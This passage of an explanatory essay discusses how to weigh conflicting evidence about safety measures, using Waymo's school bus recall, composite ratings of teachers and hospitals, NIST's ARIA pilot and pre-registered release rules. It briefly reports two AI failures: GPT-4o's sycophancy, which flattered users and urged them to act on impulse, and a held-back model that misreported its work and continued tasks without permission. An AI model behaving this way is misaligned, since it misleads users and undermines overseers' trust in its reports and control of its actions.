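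The regulator, NHTSA, had already opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta while pupils were getting off. The fix reached the whole fleet on 17 November. Three days later the Austin school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that Waymo "disagreed" (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). On 24 November NHTSA's head of defects investigation asked in an email whether Waymo had a fix and would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

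Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. The recall was the formal notice of a fix that Waymo had already installed in November, so it did not change the cars. The district has since complained of violations after both "the November software update and December recall", as if these were two separate fixes.

In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists later violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, as well as one on 1 December. According to the NTSB, the district also reported an incident on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

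| Source | Count | Period | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's recall report | 12 citations linked to the fault | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Passes with other causes |
| Austin's bus cameras | 19 violations, then 5 | 19 August to 14 November, then 1 December to 12 January | Encounters in which the cars stopped correctly |
| Atlanta's schools | At least 6 violations | May to December 2025 | The same, and the split before and after the fix |
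| NHTSA's recall query | "A majority" of incidents after the fix | Up to November 2026 | The total |
| Waymo's statement | No citations | Since March 2026 | Passes that nobody cited |

Austin's camera record is unusually good for an outside source. All 519 of the district's buses have cameras. Software flags possible violations, a contractor's staff discard the doubtful ones, and the police decide whether to issue a citation. So few of the recorded violations are likely to be false, although nobody has published how many real ones the software misses.

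### From violations to rates

The cameras recorded 19 violations in the 13 weeks up to 17 November and five in the next eight weeks. This 57% fall, from about 1.5 a week to 0.6, seems to support Waymo's claim of "material improvement", but it doesn't allow for the holidays, when school buses don't run. If Thanksgiving and Christmas took up three of the eight weeks, there was one violation per school week after the fix, and the rate fell by only about a third. With so few events, the 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of about 80% to nearly a doubling.

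Even a rate per school week has the wrong denominator. If Waymo's cars had met 50% more buses in the second period than in the first, the rate per encounter would have fallen by more than half. Miles driven are a poor substitute for the number of encounters. Waymo's cars covered about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but many of those miles were at night, at weekends or on roads without school buses.

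Waymo probably has the better denominator, which is the number of times its vehicles encountered a stopped school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for each vehicle, along with the date and software version of every incident. Waymo's reference to increased rates suggests that it already had at least some of these figures. An analyst could estimate the violation rate before and after the fix by combining the violations recorded by the cameras with the cars' record of encounters, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published the data needed.

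NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the fix is hard to use for the same reason. Austin's list up to 12 January has only five violations after 17 November, so the agency must have counted later incidents, incidents in other cities, or passes that the cameras did not record. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin and that the agency keeps the total confidential.

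Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported Waymo's comparison with human drivers, which also lacks a denominator. Austin's police had issued more than 7,000 violations to all drivers and 24 to Waymo, but Waymo's cars make up a small share of the traffic. Assistant Chief Travis Pickford pointed out that about 98% of people who received a violation in the autumn term did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with individual drivers isn't fair either, because one person may meet a stopped bus a few times a month, while Waymo's violations come from a whole fleet.

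Injuries were also too rare to show whether the fix worked. According to NHTSA, other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses across the United States between 2014 and 2023, while the Austin district alone now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo says its cars have one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers do. That may be true, but the figure covers their driving in general, not just around school buses.

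### What caused the later violations

A violation after the fix could mean that the old fault remained or that the cars had a different one. The 12 January event allows a hoop test of the first explanation, meaning a test it must pass to remain plausible. If the old fault was the cause, the car should have moved off because it computed that it was blocking the bus. In the NTSB's preliminary account, it drove on after the remote assistant wrongly answered "No". On this evidence, the old fault did not cause that violation.

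According to the same account, the Waymo car was the first to stop, and four of the five other vehicles that passed the bus did so before it. This counts in Waymo's favour, but passengers and pupils are exposed to the whole service, including the remote assistant, and a fix to the car's software can't prevent a mistake by the person advising it.

Some evidence also suggests that the fault Waymo repaired was not the only one. Waymo linked 12 citations to it. Even if all 12 were in Austin, seven of the district's 19 violations up to 14 November either had another cause or had not yet been linked to the fault. Atlanta's schools began recording violations in May, three months before the release that Waymo blames, according to NewsNation's *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus incidents*. Waymo said that in the Atlanta incident that prompted the investigation, the bus was blocking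 a driveway the Waymo car was leaving, and the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If so, the car's limited view was at least part of the cause.

The November fix therefore most plausibly dealt with one cause and left others. This would explain how Waymo could see a real improvement while the district kept finding violations. This conclusion is tentative because the public has a detailed account of only one of the later events.

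Waymo's strongest evidence is its November 2026 statement that it had received no citations since March. If its cars had still been committing one violation per school week in Austin, the chance of no citations in about 20 school weeks would be practically zero. So if the statement is complete, and the cameras and police worked as before, something changed. The cause could be the November fix, but Waymo may also have changed its software again, trained its remote assistants or kept its cars away from school buses. The statement is also compatible with NHTSA's majority if most of the later incidents happened before the end of March or did not lead to a citation.

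NHTSA has closed its original investigation and replaced it with the recall query, in which it will also examine what caused the later incidents. If it finds the fix inadequate, it can press Waymo for a new or wider recall.

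## Weighted scores that combine several indicators

An authority that rates thousands of teachers or hospitals doesn't have time to investigate conflicting indicators for each one. Many authorities therefore weight the indicators and add them into a single score, called a *composite*. A composite produces a score even when its indicators conflict, but that score can depend more on how people built it than on what happened to users.

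### Scales and weights

To build a composite, evaluators put the indicators on a common scale, give each one a weight and combine the results. In the invented school example, one simple common scale is:

*relative improvement = (value before − value after) / value before*

| Indicator | Before | After | Relative improvement | Same, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged replies per 100,000 (log) | 40 | 16 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
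| Pupils who met a harmful reply (survey) | 6% | 7% | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Incident reports per month (staff) | 12 | 30 | −1.50 | +0.17 |

Suppose the log gets a weight of 0.6 and the survey and staff reports get 0.2 each. On the uncorrected figures, the composite is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.2 × (−0.17) + 0.2 × (−1.50) = +0.03, so the filter seems to have helped slightly. With equal weights, the composite is −0.36, and the filter seems to have made things much worse. If the survey and staff reports share the remaining weight equally, the composite becomes positive when the log's weight passes about 0.58. The supplier could defend a weight of 0.6 because the log covers every reply, but a sceptical teacher could defend equal weights because the supplier runs the detector.

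The scale matters as much as the weights. Relative improvement can't exceed +1, because a count can't fall below zero, but it has no lower limit, which is why the staff reports dominate the equally weighted score. Evaluators could compare ratios instead, usually by taking logarithms, so that a rise to 2.5 times the old level offsets a fall by the same factor. The system log and the staff reports would then cancel out, and the equally weighted score would show a worsening of only about 5%. On this scale, giving the system log 37% of the weight is enough for a favourable verdict.

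Weighting the survey, staff reports and system logs equally is still a choice. If staff training causes the same error in the survey and the staff reports, that error affects two-thirds of the score.

Correcting the indicators helps more than arguing about their weights. If the detector's sensitivity fell to 0.2, the improvement in the log shrinks to +0.20. Adjusting for the estimated number of unreported incidents changes the staff figure to +0.17. With both corrections, equal weights give a composite of +0.07, and weights of 0.6 for the log and 0.2 for each of the other two indicators give +0.12. The composite is positive whenever the survey gets less than half the total weight.

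But +0.07 is weak evidence that the filter works. Even if the log figure were exact, sampling error in the other two would give the composite a 95% interval from roughly −0.15 to +0.28. The log figure adds further uncertainty because, depending on the detector's sensitivity after the filter went live, the true improvement could be anywhere from 0 to +0.80. That range would put the equally weighted composite between 0 and +0.27.

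### When a good score can offset a bad one

A weighted sum is a *compensatory* rule, because a good result on one indicator can make up for a bad result on another. *A Composite Estimator of Effective Teaching* (Mihaly, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with two alternatives. Under a *conjunctive* rule, every indicator must reach its own threshold. For example, an authority might call teaching exemplary only if it is exemplary for both pupils' learning and their effort. Under a *disjunctive* rule, one success is enough, as in US states where students can pass a high-school exit exam on any of several attempts.

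| Rule for the school filter | Uncorrected indicators | Corrected indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory: the equally weighted sum is above zero | Fail (−0.36) | Pass (+0.07) |
| Conjunctive: all three indicators improve | Fail | Fail, because of the survey |
| Disjunctive: at least one indicator improves | Pass, because of the log | Pass |

The weights in a compensatory rule determine how large a fall in one harm makes up for a given rise in another. If flagged replies have a weight of 0.6 and the other two indicators have 0.2 each, a 10% fall in flagged replies makes up for a 30% rise in the share of pupils who say they met a harmful reply. These weights suit only a head teacher who would accept that trade.

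Some trade-offs are unacceptable however large the gain. Fewer rude replies do not make up for more replies that encourage self-harm, so a conjunctive rule is better suited to severe harms. But one noisy indicator can then block a measure that works, and the risk grows as evaluators add indicators. In the table, the survey fails the filter because of a change that could easily be due to chance.

A disjunctive rule is too lenient for approving a safety measure, because an operator with enough indicators can nearly always find one that improved. It makes more sense as an alarm. A school that investigates whenever any source gets worse is cautiously applying what is in effect a conjunctive rule, since it concludes that all is well only if no source has got worse.

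### Weighting measures of teaching

In the United States, the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project tried to use data to help choose weights. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation funded it, and about 3,000 teachers volunteered. Researchers collected pupils' gains on state tests, observers' ratings of lessons and pupils' survey answers about their teachers. These correspond roughly to outcome records, front-line reports and user surveys.

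The MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) compared four sets of weights. The results for English teachers in middle schools were:

| Weights for tests / observations / survey | Correlation with gains on state tests | Correlation with gains on more demanding tests | Stability from year to year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 / 2 / 17 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
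| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 25 / 50 / 25 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

The researchers calculated the weights in the first row to best predict gains on state tests. In other grades and subjects, the same calculation gave past test gains between 65% and 91% of the weight. Reducing that weight made the composite worse at predicting state test gains but generally more stable, because averaging the three measures partly cancels out their random errors. The researchers also worried that teachers would neglect everything else if one test dominated their rating. They found "a range of reasonable weights", with state tests given 33% to 50% of the total.

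Stability matters because a rating that swings every year is a poor basis for decisions about someone's job, but a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Pupils might enjoy a charming teacher's lessons every year without learning much. The correlation with the more demanding tests is a better argument for balanced weights, but it ranges only from 0.29 to 0.34 in the table. In elementary-school maths, the composite with the most weight on state tests predicted the demanding tests best.

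The project also tested its ratings with an experiment. Researchers combined the three measures from one school year, then randomly assigned classes to teachers for the next. On average, pupils of the teachers with higher ratings learned more, by about as much as the ratings predicted. A composite can therefore help identify who causes better results. Classroom observations alone were far worse at predicting gains on state tests, with a correlation of 0.14.

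Rothstein and Mathis (2013), in *Review of Two Culminating Reports from the MET Project*, were not persuaded. They pointed out that only about a quarter to two-thirds of pupils, depending on the district, stayed with the teacher the researchers had assigned. Teachers with unusual classes, for whom bias in test gains is the greatest concern, were also under-represented.

Their more important objection is that the choice of weights affects which teachers come out on top. The project assumed that test gains, observations and surveys all reflect a single general quality of teaching, in which case the weights would make little difference. But ratings designed to predict test gains correlated at only about 0.4 with ratings designed to predict observation scores. If both followed a bell curve, only about 27% of teachers in the top tenth on one rating would be in the top tenth on the other.

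The best predictor of each measure was also its own result from the year before, whether the measure was test gains, observations or surveys. Rothstein and Mathis concluded that each measure captures a distinct part of teaching, and that data can't show which part matters most.

Mihaly and colleagues, who did the project's statistical work, found a component that all the measures share and showed that roughly equal weights tend to capture it. But they also found that the best weights depend strongly on the outcome being predicted. So the critics are right that someone has to choose the outcome first, and that this choice largely determines the weights.

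An operator judging a safety measure has a harder task than the MET researchers, who could check a rating against pupils' later test gains. The schools have no later record of how much harm each pupil suffered, but they could ask experts to review a sample of conversations and treat the experts' judgment as the outcome. Even so, 40 schools would be too few to estimate the weights with much confidence, and weights that predict which schools have the most harm may be wrong for measuring a *change* in harm.

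Authorities have sometimes adopted composite scores before anyone had checked how consistent they were. Schweig, Mihaly and Doan observed in *The Consistency of Composite Ratings of Teacher Effectiveness* (2019) that researchers had studied the individual measures but knew little about whether the combined ratings were reliable enough for high-stakes decisions.

### Hospital stars and unstable weights

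When evaluators can't agree on an outcome to predict, they may let a statistical model derive the weights from how the indicators move together. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, did this when it began rating hospitals from one to five stars in 2016. It sorted dozens of measures into seven groups. Officials set the group weights at 22% each for mortality, safety, readmissions and patients' experience, and 4% each for the other three.

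Within each group, CMS used a latent variable model, which is based on the assumption that one unseen quality drives all the measures. The model gives the most weight to measures that correlate strongly with the others. CMS re-estimated it for each release, so the weights could change even if CMS had not decided that one kind of harm had become more important.

This caused trouble in 2018, when new data changed the weights in the safety group. The model had given most of the weight to a broad index of complications, but it now shifted most of that weight to complications after hip and knee replacements. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned that it would drop from five stars to three. After hospitals objected, CMS postponed the release.

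A version of the school example shows how such a jump can happen. Suppose that, across the 40 schools, the survey correlates at 0.3 with both the log and the staff reports, which correlate at 0.2 with each other. In a one-quality model with standardised indicators, each indicator's weight is proportional to *λ / (1 − λ²)*, where *λ* is its correlation with the unseen quality. *λ²* is 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.45 for the survey and 0.2 for each of the other two indicators. The survey therefore gets 52% of the weight, and the log and the staff reports get 24% each.

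Suppose the log's two correlations swap the following year, to 0.2 with the survey and 0.3 with staff reports. Staff reports would then get 52% and the survey would drop to 24%. With 40 schools, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.3 runs from about 0 to 0.56, so chance could easily produce the swap. CMS had far more hospitals, which makes random swings smaller, but its model was still sensitive to changes in the data.

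Since 2021 CMS has used a simple average of the standardised measures in each group, so a hospital can now work out why its rating changed. The result still depends on which measures the hospital reports. Each safety measure counts for 2.75% of the total score if the hospital reports all eight, but 5.5% if it reports only four. Simple averaging also treats a rare infection and a common complication as equally important, which is another value judgment.

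An average can also give a high rating to a hospital with poor safety. In 2025 CMS proposed to deny a fifth star to hospitals in the bottom quarter for safety, however well they did on other measures. This would add a minimum safety requirement to a score that otherwise lets strong results offset weak ones.

### Annotators and testers in NIST's pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods, has tried to combine human judgments of AI systems in a similar way through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the first pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025).

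One of the tasks, TV Spoilers, was to discuss a television series without giving away the plot. NIST tested applications at three levels. In model testing, it sent them a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, and in field testing, people used it as they might at home. Annotators then labelled the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST converted the labels and answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk.

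Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, call the structure that combines these scores a *measurement tree*. The data are at the bottom, and each point above summarises the points below it by a rule that the designers choose. The rule can be an average, a maximum or something else. For one application on the TV Spoilers task, the tree gave these scores:

| Testing level | Annotators | Testers | Score for the level |
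|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 2.29 | No questionnaire | 2.29 |
| Red teaming | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.55 |
| Field testing | 3.58 | 5.00 | 4.29 |

The application's overall score was 4.29. Greenberg and colleagues confirm how the researchers reached it: they averaged annotators and testers within each level and then took the maximum across levels. Other defensible rules would have given different scores from the same data:

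| Rule | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Average within levels, maximum across them (published) | 4.29 |
| Average at both steps | 3.38 |
| Maximum at both steps | 5.00 |
| Annotators only, maximum across levels | 3.75 |
| As published, but with the mean of the field testers' questionnaire items instead of the median | 3.55 |

If a buyer rejected any application that scored above 4, the decision would have depended on the choice of rule. Taking the maximum across levels is cautious, because low risk at two levels can't offset high risk at the third. But the maximum also tends to be a score that chance has pushed up. If the true risk were 3.0 at every level and each estimate had a standard error of 0.5, the highest of the three estimates would average about 3.4.

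An application on the Meal Planner task illustrates the danger of combining indicators. Its combined score was 6.30, entirely because of model testing, although it scored 2.80 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues caution that some of the high model-testing scores came from small samples.

The field testers' score of 5.00 on TV Spoilers is the median of five figures. Their median answers were 5.00 each for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, 1.67 for inaccuracy, and 0 for whether the application had revealed spoilers. The high "risk" score therefore reflects an application that testers found mediocre, though their typical answer was that it had revealed no spoilers.

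That is reasonable for the pilot, which was designed to measure whether applications are valid and reliable, including whether they are useful. But an operator who took 4.29 as a measure of danger would misread it. If the application had refused to discuss the plot at all, it would have revealed no spoilers, but its score could well have been worse. The school filter would have the same problem if the school counted pupils' annoyance about blocked homework questions in a score it called "harm".

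The scales may not be equivalent either. The questions on helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction had seven answers, so 5.00 is the middle one. One step towards "satisfying" would lower that item to 3.33. Annotators answered different questions, so the gap between 3.58 and 5.00 doesn't show that testers saw more risk in the same conversations.

NIST (2025) warns that scores for different applications are not comparable, because each had a different task. Greenberg and colleagues add that the pilot's scores do not account for uncertainty, which matters because only 19 people did the field testing. NIST says it intends to explore weighting the indicators. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) explain that NIST does not set thresholds, so an operator would have to decide what score is acceptable.

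### One score or a dashboard

The alternative to a composite is a dashboard, which shows the indicators side by side and leaves readers to weigh them. Supporters of composites can fairly reply that this only hides the weighting. A head teacher deciding whether to keep the filter has to weigh the log against the survey, whether or not she writes down a number. If she publishes her weights, parents can challenge them.

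A dashboard also makes it easier for the supplier to quote the 60% fall in flagged replies and leave out the other figures. A composite with weights fixed in advance makes this harder, although a supplier who chooses the weights afterwards can still give the favourable figures more weight. Mihaly and colleagues cite early research in which fixed statistical rules were more accurate than people's judgment, but in that research there was a measured outcome to predict. The finding gives little support to a composite score for harm to pupils when nobody has measured that harm independently.

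One serious objection to weighted scores is that a good average can hide a severe failure. Suppose flagged replies about self-harm had doubled from 2 to 4 per 100,000 while all other flagged replies fell from 38 to 12. The log would still show the same 60% improvement. A careless dashboard can hide the failure too, because the log figure is already a composite that gives every type of flagged reply the same weight. An operator that wants to protect pupils from the worst harms has to show those harms separately, whether it uses a score or a dashboard.

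An operator can also raise its composite score by making an indicator less accurate. If the schools discouraged staff from filing reports and the monthly count fell to 6, the staff figure would change from −1.50 to +0.50. The equally weighted composite would rise from −0.36 to +0.31, although pupils would be no better off. On a dashboard, someone would at least see that the improvement came from a sudden drop in reports.

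In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, says a single number is "often insufficient" for systems as complex as AI. A measurement tree is partly an attempt to provide both an overall score and the figures behind it. Greenberg and colleagues also define a strict way to compare two trees. If higher scores mean more risk, one tree ranks as safer only when its score at every point is equal or lower. By that standard, the schools' results before and after the filter can't be ranked, because the log score improved and the survey score got worse.

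Refusing to rank them is honest, but it doesn't help the head teacher decide what to do. Mihaly and colleagues describe an older view that suits her position, in which a composite helps an organisation decide and separate measures help it understand what to change. She could publish the three corrected indicators with their intervals, list severe harms separately, and add a composite under several sets of weights. She should also state that the composite stops being reliably positive once the survey gets half the weight. Parents who trust their children's answers more than the log could then see how much giving the survey more weight changes the result.

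## Decision rules fixed before the results

In April 2025 OpenAI had conflicting evidence about whether to release an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. OpenAI gives its account of the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had generally done well on offline tests, which use prepared prompts. It had also done well in an *A/B test*, in which a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour and ratings with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who try out each new model thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and completed the release on 25 April.

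By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

The favourable evidence was weaker than it looked. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so good offline results did not show whether the model was sycophantic. The company had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, then used the same kind of rating in the A/B test, where a model trained to win approval would tend to do well.

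Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The Decoder, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but that it did better in the A/B test because users came back more often. In both accounts, OpenAI decided which evidence to believe after it had seen the results.

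### What OpenAI has done since

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, it made a more specific commitment to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good.

This decision rule is incomplete because OpenAI did not say how many testers have to object, how sure they must be, or who can overrule them.

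OpenAI also began to measure sycophancy, the fault it had missed. Its *GPT-5 System Card* lists less sycophancy among that model's main improvements, and *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the figures. On prepared prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a drop of 64%. In early tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The two methods gave similar results, although OpenAI ran both. In October 2025, OpenAI added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

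Some outside evidence supports the improvement. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI has retired GPT-4o. It also says that the non-profit lab Transluce found a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, less likely to reinforce apparent delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks unaided. It was worse in that it was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes continued a task without asking permission.

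So OpenAI did not let better performance make up for worse safety. But this was an easier case than the one in 2025, because the model did badly on the company's own alignment tests. This decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do if every test looked good and only the testers were uneasy. An outsider also can't judge whether the company followed a rule without knowing what the standard was and when OpenAI set it.

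### What to write down beforehand

*Pre-specification* means writing down the indicators, any weights and the decision rule before seeing the results. Its main purpose is to stop people from choosing the evidence that suits them. Every survey has flaws, so an operator who sees good results in the logs and bad results in the survey can always find a reason to dismiss the survey.

The operator first chooses a *primary indicator*, which should improve if the measure works, and sets the smallest improvement that would justify the measure. It then chooses *guardrail metrics*, which need not improve but must not get worse by more than a stated amount, called the margin.

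To pass a guardrail, the operator needs evidence of *non-inferiority*, meaning that any worsening is smaller than the margin. In practice, the whole confidence interval for the worsening must lie below the margin. This is much more demanding than finding no significant worsening. A survey of 20 pupils is so small that it would almost never find a significant change, however bad the filter was, but it would also almost never show non-inferiority.

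Choosing the margin is a value judgement. If 6% of pupils now receive a harmful reply each month, a margin of 1.5 percentage points means accepting up to 15 more affected pupils in every 1,000, an increase of a quarter. The schools should ask parents and staff whether that is acceptable, rather than pick 1.5 points because it is the smallest change their survey can detect.

The operator also has to name the people who will review the evidence. They should include someone who gains nothing from the launch, and whoever reads the complaints and transcripts should ideally form a view before seeing the numbers. Then the operator defines what counts as a conflict, for example when the primary indicator improves but a guardrail's interval crosses the margin. Finally, it writes down what it will do for each pattern of results, including an inconclusive one, and by what date.

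### Spotify's rule for releasing a change

Spotify, the music streaming company, has published a rule of this kind. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain that the company recommends releasing a change only if it meets four conditions:

- At least one success metric is significantly better.
- Every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior.
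- No success metric, guardrail metric or other monitored metric is significantly worse.
- No check on the quality of the experiment has failed.

In Spotify's example, a team wants people to play more music. The success metric is minutes of music played, and minutes of podcasts played is a guardrail because the team doesn't want music to gain only at the expense of podcasts. Spotify also tracks whether more users experience a crash. The main quality check compares the number of users in each group with the number planned, since a mismatch suggests that something went wrong when users were assigned to groups.

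The second and third conditions catch different problems. Suppose a guardrail has a margin of 1.5 points. If the estimated worsening is 0.5 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.8, the metric is non-inferior but significantly worse. It passes the second condition and fails the third, and the team knows that it has done a little damage. If the estimate is 1 point, with an interval from −0.8 to +2.8, the metric fails the second condition and passes the third, because the team can't tell whether the metric has worsened at all or by more than the margin.

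It may be fine for a music service to release a feature that improves any one of several metrics, but the operator of a safety measure should require it to improve the outcome it was designed for. A filter meant to reduce harmful replies should have to reduce them, and the supplier shouldn't be able to point to faster response times instead.

The quality check should come first. The schools would check whether the same detector ran in both periods, whether similar pupils answered both surveys and whether staff training changed in between. The training did change, so this check would have shown that the two staff counts should not be compared directly.

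### Requiring every criterion or only one

A conjunctive rule approves a safety measure only if it meets every criterion, so adding criteria leads to more good measures being rejected. A disjunctive rule requires only one criterion to be met, so adding criteria leads to more useless measures being approved. How often these errors occur depends on the false positive rate and power of the tests used. The *false positive rate* is the chance that a test finds an improvement when there is none. *Power* is the chance that it detects a real improvement of a given size.

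Suppose a rule has three criteria, each with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, and that chance affects each one independently. If the measure has to pass all three, the chance that a measure that works on all of them is approved is:

*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or 51%*

If one pass is enough, the chance of approving a measure that does nothing is:

*1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.143, or 14%*

| The measure really works on | Chance of approval if all three must pass | Chance of approval if one is enough |
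|---|---|---|
| All three criteria | 51% | 99% |
| Two of the three | 3% | 96% |
| None | 0.01% | 14% |

The middle row shows why the choice matters. A 96% chance of approval is alarming if the third criterion covers a serious harm, but if that harm is minor, a 3% chance means a good measure will very likely be rejected.

Medicines regulators have long dealt with this problem, because most drug trials measure several outcomes, or *endpoints*. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) advises companies running trials to specify every endpoint and analysis in advance, and not to change the statistical plan once they know which patients got the drug.

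It should also say whether the drug has to succeed on every main endpoint or only one. A migraine drug might have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. For a burn treatment, either faster healing or less scarring might be enough if nobody knows beforehand which to expect.

By the FDA's figures, a trial with two endpoints at 80% power each has a 64% chance of passing both. The FDA allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit on a single endpoint. That chance rises to about 7% if a drug can succeed on any of three endpoints, and to about 22% with ten.

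When passing any one criterion is enough, the simplest way to limit false positives is to divide the permitted false positive rate by the number of criteria, so that each of three tests uses about 1.7% instead of 5%. When every criterion must be passed, Schultzberg and colleagues instead divide the permitted chance of missing a real effect. To keep that chance at 20% overall, each of three tests can have at most a 6.7% chance of a miss, so each needs 93% power. That takes roughly 60% more data than 80% power. Without this correction, a change tested at 80% power on each of ten independent guardrails would have less than an 11% chance of passing them all, even if it harmed none of them.

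Relaxing the standard for each test, say from 5% to 7%, would make an "all must pass" rule easier to meet. The FDA rejects this because it would weaken the evidence on each aspect of the disease that it considers critical. The same objection applies to a guardrail against self-harm.

Real indicators are rarely independent. If the three criteria always rose and fell together, either rule would have 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, the same as a single test. Surveys and staff reports will usually fall between independence and perfect correlation, so the figures in the table only roughly indicate the size of the problem.

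### When one mistake costs more than the other

A 5% false positive rate and 80% power are not based on what is at stake in a particular school. Removing a filter that works exposes pupils to harm, while keeping one that doesn't work wastes money, blocks some homework questions and may give parents false confidence. If one mistake is worse than the other, the operator should require more evidence before making the decision that risks it.

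If *p* is the probability that the measure works, the expected loss is lower from keeping it when:

*p × cost of wrongly removing it > (1 − p) × cost of wrongly keeping it*

Suppose the schools decide that wrongly removing the filter would be three times as bad as wrongly keeping it, and assign the two mistakes losses of 30 and 10 points. They also think the filter has a 60% chance of working. Keeping it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, and removing it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 30 = 18 points. They should keep the filter unless the chance that it works drops below 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%.

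The decision can reverse if the filter itself does harm. If a reviewer found that it sometimes withholds good answers from pupils who ask for help with self-harm, the schools might rate the harm of wrongly keeping it at 90 points. They would then need *p* to be above 75% to keep the filter, so at the same 60% they should switch it off or repair it.

The calculation also limits what more evidence is worth. Under the original point values, the schools expect to lose 4 points by keeping the filter, so even a perfect study could save them at most 4 points. A larger survey costing the equivalent of 1 point would be worthwhile if it could prevent more than a quarter of that loss.

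Comparing the harm from each kind of mistake can also settle the choice between the two rules in the table. If a measure is equally likely to work on all three criteria or on none, requiring all three is better only when wrongly keeping the measure is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as wrongly removing it. That may be true of a new drug, since patients can usually stay on the old one, but it is less likely for a filter that is already protecting pupils. The comparison leaves out measures that reduce one harm but worsen another, which are the main reason for having guardrails.

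These costs are opinions, so the head teacher should publish them for parents to challenge, as she would the weights in a composite.

### A rule for the school filter

In the invented school example, nobody wrote a rule before adding the filter. Suppose someone had written one that used harmful replies confirmed by human readers as the primary indicator and the survey as a guardrail with a margin of 1.5 points. Staff reports would not determine whether the filter passed or failed, because the reporting rate is too unstable. But if reports rose by more than half, someone would have to read them all.

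| Result | Action fixed in advance |
|---|---|
| Confirmed harm falls by at least 30%, and the survey is non-inferior | Keep the filter |
| The log improves, but the survey or the human check is inconclusive | Continue, enlarge the survey and investigate, with a decision by the end of the next term |
| Confirmed harm does not fall | Replace the filter |
| The whole survey interval lies above 1.5 points | Suspend the filter, except for replies about self-harm, and find the cause |
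| The filter withholds a good answer from a pupil in danger | Stop blocking that type of reply the same day |

The rule in the last row needs no statistical test, because an operator can't wait for enough deaths to reach significance. The FDA makes a related point about drug trials, where deaths are often too few to be the main endpoint but should still be collected and analysed because they are so important.

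Under the rule, the primary indicator is inconclusive because, although flagged replies fell by 60%, nobody has read a sample of the unflagged ones. The survey's interval, from −0.8 to +2.8 points, extends beyond the margin of 1.5, so the survey fails the non-inferiority test. Staff reports more than doubled, so someone has to read them.

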